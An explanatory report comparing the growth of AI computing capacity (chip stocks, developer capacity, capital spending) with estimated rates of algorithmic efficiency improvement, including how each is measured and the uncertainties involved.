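# Is AI research keeping pace with the growth of AI computing infrastructure?

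## What is being compared, and what keeping pace would mean

Developers of artificial intelligence improve their models by using more computing hardware and by finding better methods of using it. The hardware consists of specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. The methods range from the design of a model to the choice of text it learns from. Companies have been increasing their stock of chips several-fold every few years, and people disagree about whether research is improving as fast or whether companies are adding chips faster than anyone can turn them into better AI. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, since "hardware" can mean the world's whole stock of chips or the computation behind a single model, research has no natural unit, and "keeping pace" has at least three meanings.

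### What the chips do

AI compute means the computing capacity of chips built for AI, or the amount of calculation done on them. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts total their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins with pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training follows. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers,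 often on mathematics or programming tasks with checkable results. The report classes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labor-intensive. The research institute Epoch AI argued in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that the two stages also turn compute into capability at different rates.

Developers also use chips to run experiments, most of which customers never see. Researchers try an idea on a small model and then on larger ones, because success at small scale doesn't guarantee success at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. R&D compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments and model development. Inference compute is the computing power needed to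 run a finished model, chiefly to serve users. Models that reason at length before answering need more inference compute per question.

The world's total capacity, one company's capacity and the training compute of one model (the FLOP used to train it) are different quantities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A company with a small share can expand its compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of that supply. Some developers mostly rent their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute each developer uses rather than the chips it owns.

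Training compute also differs from capacity in that it is a total, whereas capacity is a rate. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on the company's disclosures, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure also covers post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. If the chips sustain 40% of that rate, about 29,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A company with a million H100-equivalents would be using about 3% of its stock, leaving the rest for experiments, other models and users. It could quadruple its capacity without changing the training compute of its best model.

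### Measuring research by the hardware it saves

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If a new method lets a developer reach the same capability with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Despite the name, the measure also includes improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects may account for most of the gains.

For a single method, the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the method's benefit without using it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) describes how to estimate this gain by comparing a smaller model that uses the method with a larger one that does not, on the same benchmark. The two models should be as alike as possible in other respects. If the smaller model took 10^23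 FLOP to train, the larger took 5 × 10^23, and they score the same, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. If the smaller model scores higher, 5 is a lower bound.

Effective compute puts hardware and methods into one number:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. A developer who uses 10 times the base year's compute with methods that are 3 times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Reaching the same capability with the base year's methods would have required 30 times the base year's compute.

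The formula simplifies by treating A as a single number that applies to every model. Some methods are scale-dependent: their compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces much of the measured progress to such methods. When gains depend on scale, the result of a comparison depends on which year's model is being reproduced. Suppose that the methods of 2024 give a gain of 10 on runs of the size common in 2020, and a gain of 50 on the much larger runs of 2024. Reproducing a 2020 model with the newer methods then takes a tenth of the original compute, while matching a 2024 model with the older methods takes 50 times as much. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that discussions often conflate these two numbers. It also cites work on image recognition in which the estimated rate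 of progress changed by about a factor of ten depending on the performance level chosen as the target.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the definition still harder to apply. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. This appears to be a gain of more than thirtyfold because the usual accounting omits the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not give the student's developer a way to surpass the teacher. The compute needed to copy existing capabilities can therefore fall rapidly without an equally rapid rise in A at the frontier.

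### Why growth is compared in logarithms

Suppose that training compute grows 4× in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6×. Effective compute then grows 4 × 6 = 24×. These are round numbers, but plausible ones. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about 4× a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

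How much of this growth came from hardware? Ordinary subtraction gives no clean answer. Effective compute has gone from 1 to 24, an increase of 23. More compute alone would have added 3 and better methods alone would have added 5. The other 15 exist only because the two multiply, and any division of them is arbitrary. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

ln 24 = ln 4 + ln 6, or 3.18 ≈ 1.39 + 1.79

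Hardware accounts for 1.39 / 3.18, or about 44%, of the logarithmic growth, and efficiency for the other 56%. These shares stay the same whether both trends continue for two years or ten. Logarithms also suit AI because, in Epoch AI's simplified picture, each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by about the same amount.

A growth factor of g per year converts to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Growth of 4× a year means doubling every 6 months, 6× means doubling about every 4.6 months, and the combined 24× means doubling about every 2.6 months. Writers on algorithmic efficiency often use a halving time instead, which is the time in which the compute required for a fixed result halves. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, reported a halving time of roughly eight months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8×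 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes such conversions to show that several estimates in different units nearly agree.

In an early application of effective compute, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the amount available to the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Raw training compute rose 300,000 times, and efficiency gains accounted for the remaining factor of 25. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute contributed about 80% of the growth. Hernandez and Brown still declined to say which had mattered more, because they thought their efficiency estimate was conservative.

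These shares are an accounting breakdown and do not establish causes. If researchers needed the added chips to discover the better methods, or if the methods help only in large runs, then removing the hardware behind the 44% would also eliminate part of the 56% attributed to methods.

### Two yardsticks of output

All of these definitions rely on some measure of capability. Two measures are widely used, and they can give quite different results for the same model.

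Pretraining loss is a model's average error, after the first stage of training, in predicting text kept out of its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. A probability of 25% contributes 1.39 and a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also use perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

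In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction, which loss measures, is the thing to track. Loss also avoids a common problem with benchmarks, which stop distinguishing between models once all of them score near 100%.

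Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Measuring loss alone would therefore miss the research that separates GPT-4o from o3.

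Comparisons between companies are even harder. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model's software splits text into tokens, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out. OpenAI's published figures come from held-out data in its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures are useful for tracking the progress of OpenAI's models, but much less useful for judging whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

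The other yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), measures finished models by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Its statistical method estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve. The score is close to the floor when capability is far below difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above, so a benchmark best distinguishes models whose capability is near its difficulty. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the ECI can place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores of 127, 137 and 149 above are from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

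The ECI has the same faults as the benchmarks it is based on. Developers can tune a model to popular tests, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. A model with a higher overall score can also be worse in a particular field. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

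Sources also disagree about whether the scale has equal steps. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* denies that any existing measure has equal steps in this sense. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. A steeper ECI line is therefore reasonable evidence of faster progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about anything else.

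### Three questions about keeping pace

In the most literal sense, research keeps pace if algorithms improve at least as fast as hardware grows. In the worked example they do, at 6× against 4×. But the answer depends on which hardware is counted. If a company's capacity grows 4× while the training compute of its largest model grows 2×, because most of the new chips serve users, then efficiency growth of 3× is slower than the growth in capacity but faster than the growth in training compute. Matching hardware growth also has no special importance. Compute growth of 4× and efficiency growth of 3× multiply to 12×, so research that is "falling behind" in this sense may be moving very fast.

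Whether researchers can put the added hardware to productive use is a separate question that depends on research labor, the work of finding and testing ideas, done by people or AI. Testing ideas takes chips, but extra chips add little without ideas to test. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, compute and labor combine in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and surplus chips are useless. Anywhere below 1, adding chips to a fixed amount of research labor can raise research output only up to a limit. At 1 or above, there is no such limit, although each further chip may still add less than the one before.

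Investors are more directly concerned with whether the results are worth what the hardware costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest AI developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, substantially more than their current profits. A company can make a real scientific advance and still fail to earn back what the advance cost.

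Three hypothetical companies show how the answers can differ. Each grows from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents in a year, at an added cost of $10 billion. For simplicity, added revenue stands in for the value of the results.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in hardware | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 6× | 2× | 6× |
| Use of the added chips | Mostly idle | Larger training run, more users | Useful experiments |
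| Added revenue | $3 billion | $15 billion | $4 billion |
| Do algorithms improve as fast as hardware grows? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do the added chips do productive work? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are the results worth the cost? | No | Yes | No |

Company A found its better methods in small tests that would have fit on the chips it already had. Company B discovered little, but it trained a bigger model with familiar methods, and customers paid for it. Company C used its chips well and made the same sixfold gain as Company A. Competitors then copied the methods, and prices fell.

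## How fast AI hardware capacity is growing

All three companies in that example quadrupled their hardware in a year. OpenAI did roughly the same in both 2024 and 2025. The world's total stock of AI chips grew more slowly, about tripling in 2025, and capital spending at the largest technology companies has been rising about 70% a year. These rates are compatible, but most come from one institute, Epoch AI, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

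### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nobody publishes a full count, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips of each type from revenue, prices, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It then converts those numbers to H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

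For most of the 90% ranges in this data, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing chips and has disclosed some shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. The count leaves out chips from smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Neither should distort the growth rate much, because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock. The count also includes delivered chips that are not yet running.

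The stock of computing capacity and the yearly additions to it can grow at different rates. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, it gained about 13 million that year. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would come to about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Another year at the same pace would give growth of 2.6×, and the rate would keep falling toward 2.5×. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed one-year growth of 2.6× in computing capacity, which is consistent with this calculation.

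In an earlier estimate, from January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a higher trend of 3.3× a year to chip sales since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. That period includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so 2.5× is the better figure for the present pace.

Capacity also grows faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of them were a faster type. That is about a tenth of all the AI chip capacity sold up to the end of 2025.

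### Capacity at individual developers

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100-equivalents in three steps:

1. It treats the disclosed figure as the power drawn by the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other building loads.
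2. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of about one quarter for installation.
3. It divides the power among those chips, using the consumption of each type together with its share of the server and other equipment.

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this basis. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,210 with GB200s. This is why OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power supply. Its power supply rose 3.2× in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its capacity rose 4.5×, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Over the two years from the end of 2023, capacity grew about 17×.

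The figure for the end of 2025 looks fairly solid. Epoch AI also estimated it by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, by the going price of chip time, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, however, the same method gives about 506,000, well above the estimate from power, and this lowers growth in 2025 from 4.5× to 3.2×. "About 4× a year" is therefore a reasonable summary, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a more precise figure.

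For the other developers the evidence is thinner. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
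| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for the Google and Meta laboratories are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than its capacity. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2024 is 209,000 H100-equivalents, which would mean growth of 5.7× in 2025. But the 2024 estimate is based on reported spending, while the 2025 estimate is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how Anthropic's capacity compared with its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill grew only 2.7× in 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, although much of the new capacity may have arrived late in the year.

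### Spending in 2026

Spending figures are more recent. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending has been growing about 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending.

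A developer's computing capacity usually grows faster than its spending, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. But in 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI, which suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main cause. Anthropic may also have paid a large premium to rent a data center from SpaceXAI. Higher prices therefore explain some of the jump in Anthropic's spending, and its capacity may have grown less than that jump suggests.

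Contracts for later years are larger still. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The full 5 gigawatts would be more than three times the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI's memo.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out and neared half a trillion dollars in 2025. The companies define capital expenditure differently on their earnings calls, and only some include leased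 equipment, so Epoch AI added together the cash spending and new finance leases reported in their financial filings. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found similar growth of 72%, both for the second quarter of 2025 over a year earlier and for the latest four quarters over the preceding four.

### More money and cheaper computation

The capacity that companies add in a year equals the money they spend on chips times the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in computation per dollar at about 30% a year. With spending up 70%:

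1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

On the logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of this growth (0.53 of 0.79) and cheaper computation for one-third.

Chip prices support the 30% figure. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100, which began selling in volume around the end of 2022, costs about $25,000. A B200, which followed two years later, costs about $37,000 and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent costs roughly $14,600. A dollar therefore bought 1.7 times as much computation after two years, or 31% more each year.

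The product, 2.2×, is below the measured growth in additions of about 2.5× a year. Several factors could explain the gap, though Epoch AI has not estimated how much each contributes. Capital expenditure also covers buildings and ordinary servers, so spending on AI chips can grow faster than the total. Buyers outside the five companies may have expanded faster. Some companies also design their own chips, and a shift toward these increases the capacity bought per dollar. Google's TPUv7 costs it about $5,000 per H100-equivalent in the same data, because Google pays its suppliers directly and does not pay Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI considers 70% growth in spending consistent with capacity growth of 2× to 3×.

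If investors became more cautious and spending stopped rising after 2026, the stock of AI hardware would grow considerably more slowly but would still more than double in two years. In the projection above, the stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If each dollar continued to buy 30% more computation every year, the same annual budget would add 43 million in 2027 and 56 million in 2028. The stock would grow 1.8× in the first year and 1.6× in the second.

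### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

The leading developers can't go on enlarging their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and works through an illustration. Take a share of 20%, let the two companies' compute quadruple each year, and let the world's merely triple. Their compute then grows 4/3 as fast as the world's, and after *t* years their share is

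0.20 × (4/3)^t

The share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles from 20% to 40% in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to about 2.5. It reaches 80% within five years.

The answer depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, as the later sales data suggest, while the two companies keep quadrupling theirs, their share doubles in about a year and a half and reaches 80% in three. The leading developers also have less room to grow if they all expand at once. The medians in the table above add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025. If those five laboratories' combined capacity grew a third faster than the world's, they would account for the entire stock in about three and a half years. In practice, expanding would become difficult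 sooner, because other customers hold much of the capacity under long-term contracts.

Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the industry's computing capacity, it can sustain 4× annual growth only if the industry also grows 4× a year. If each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, spending would have to rise 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year. Epoch AI considers spending of about $1 trillion plausible for 2027. Spending would then need to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' computing capacity has to slow toward the worldwide rate.

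### Why growth might slow sooner

Growth could slow before the leading developers reach the limits of how far they can expand, because larger projects take longer. In an essay drawing on spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for a data center, a power plant or eventually a chip factory to be built.

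| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Close to zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

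Long lead times slow growth only if investors fund expansions one at a time. The essay assumes they will, because the returns are too uncertain to order everything at once. Investors would wait to see what the models from one expansion earn before paying for the next, so each delay would push back every later expansion.

The essay starts with OpenAI's compute, worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035. A rough reconstruction accounts for the five-year delay by adding a year to lead times for each tenfold increase in compute. Each 2.2× step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34), so it takes about a third of a year longer than the step before. The first step takes 1.34 years instead of one, the second 1.68 and the fifth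 2.71, so five steps take about ten years instead of five.

The assumption that investors wait is weak. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program, and lenders have since provided nearly that much, as Epoch AI documented in August 2026. Much of the lending was arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged, though Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the possible losses. Builders can also work faster than the table implies. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can build several sites at once or apply for permits before securing funding. The essay acknowledges some of this and says the effect might be half as large. Its baseline has already proved too low, since OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew 2.4× in 2025 and the plan for 2026 implies a further tripling.

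Physical supply is harder to increase quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026 identified high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the processor) as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, rather than the supply of processors. Manufacturers can expand, but according to the lead-time essay, major chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and a significant factory upgrade takes about two years.

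Adding electricity supply involves similar delays. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* in January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and a data center typically needs about twice the rated power of its chips. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

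Funding may also become a constraint, though lenders are willing for now. As of June 2026, the five big spenders' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to fund further growth from borrowing, reserves or new investors. Computing infrastructure had already grown from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP.

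### Whether a slowdown has begun

The 2026 spending data show no slowdown. The five companies' capital expenditure was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, slightly above the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February from the 70% trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends that trend to $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a somewhat lower figure of nearly $700 billion for 2026 and judged that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. In July, Google raised its planned spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026).

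The trend in chip sales is less clear. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in capacity additions has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only just begun shipping its new Rubin chips, and its accounts to the end of July 2026 included no revenue from them.

OpenAI's plans imply a mild slowdown in the growth of its power capacity. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, down from about 3×. Computing capacity would grow faster than power capacity if chips become more efficient.

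The largest single sites show the clearest hint of a pause. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten, again because chips have become more efficient. Around June 2026, Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would take the capacity record in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. No site on its list was due to pass that until October 2027, when one built for Google DeepMind would reach 2.0 million. By January 2028 Meta's Hyperion would hold the record at 3.7 million. That is 3.4 times the July 2026 figure after 18 months, whereas doubling every seven months would have given almost six times. However, the list may be incomplete. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so some sites that will open in late 2027 may not have been visible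 when Epoch AI compiled it. Developers can also keep adding capacity across more sites while the single-site record stands still.

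## How fast algorithms are improving, and how that is measured

The world's stock of AI chips has lately been growing about 2.6× a year, and OpenAI's computing capacity about 4×. The rate of algorithmic improvement is much less certain. Epoch AI surveyed estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves in pretraining and found that they range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including margins of error. It concluded that the evidence supports "several times per year" but no particular number.

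Estimating how fast algorithms are improving requires knowing each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks can't be used to compare models released several years apart because newer models soon score near the maximum. Researchers have worked around these gaps in different ways, and some have ended up measuring different things.

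### The early estimates

The simplest method is to fix a score and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won a leading contest in the field in 2012. By 2019, a newer network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year (44^(1/7)).

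This is a direct measurement, but it covers one task at a level of performance that was already outdated by 2019. On this measure, algorithms also improved much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs grew, which by the same researchers' count was at least eightfold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended the question to text by fitting a formula to more than 200 published test results for models from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates a model's error to its size, training data and year. It gives an estimated rate of algorithmic improvement of 2.8× a year, with a 95% range of 1.8× to 5.3×. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement in models than better algorithms did.

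Formulas of this kind usually assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and Epoch AI takes his argument seriously. He calculated that in one case the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the published one.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

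Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of benchmarks wearing out with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, the expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 96%.

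The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. To fix the units, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any relationship between capability and either of them is a finding rather than an assumption. Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

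### From capability to efficiency

To find out how much of that rise came from better methods, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods (including the data). A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

The obvious approach would be to plot every model's capability against its compute and take the slope as k. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this would credit compute with some of the gains from methods. The researchers instead looked within families of models that share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size:

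1. They estimated k separately for three generations of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, using four models from each. The average was 0.168.
2. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model with a training compute estimate, leaving out distilled models.
3. They measured how fast b rose among models at the frontier of capability. The answer was 0.297 units a year.
4. They converted that rise into compute. Better methods worth 0.297 units save a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

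So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. If capability rose 0.55 units a year and methods supplied 0.30, compute supplied the other 0.25. With k at 0.168, those 0.25 units correspond to training compute growing about 4.5× a year. By this rough estimate, methods account for 54% of the progress and compute for 46%, although the two trends come from somewhat different sets of models.

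The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models from one company. The three generations disagree about it:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year, models at the frontier of capability | Efficiency gain per year, models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

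A small change in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. If compute adds less capability, methods must account for more of the observed gains, and each unit of gain is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above most earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is therefore 1× to 50×.

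The last column of the table follows the models with the highest b at each date, even if larger models were more capable. Its central estimate is higher, at 9× a year (range 3× to 40×). A developer can build one of the most capable models by putting a lot of compute into mediocre methods, so the most capable models may not use the best methods available.

Other choices changed the estimate less. When the researchers put distilled models back in, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and their estimate was 5× a year.

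An average over the whole period may also hide a change of pace. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration, of 90%, on the ECI and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If k stayed at 0.168 and training compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, efficiency growth would have risen from about 1.8× to about 13× a year. That probably exaggerates the change in training efficiency, because reasoning models owe part of their advantage to using more compute on each answer.

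### Why the direct checks disagree so much

Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate of improvement without k, by looking for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less training compute. These direct comparisons gave rates from 2× to 400× a year.

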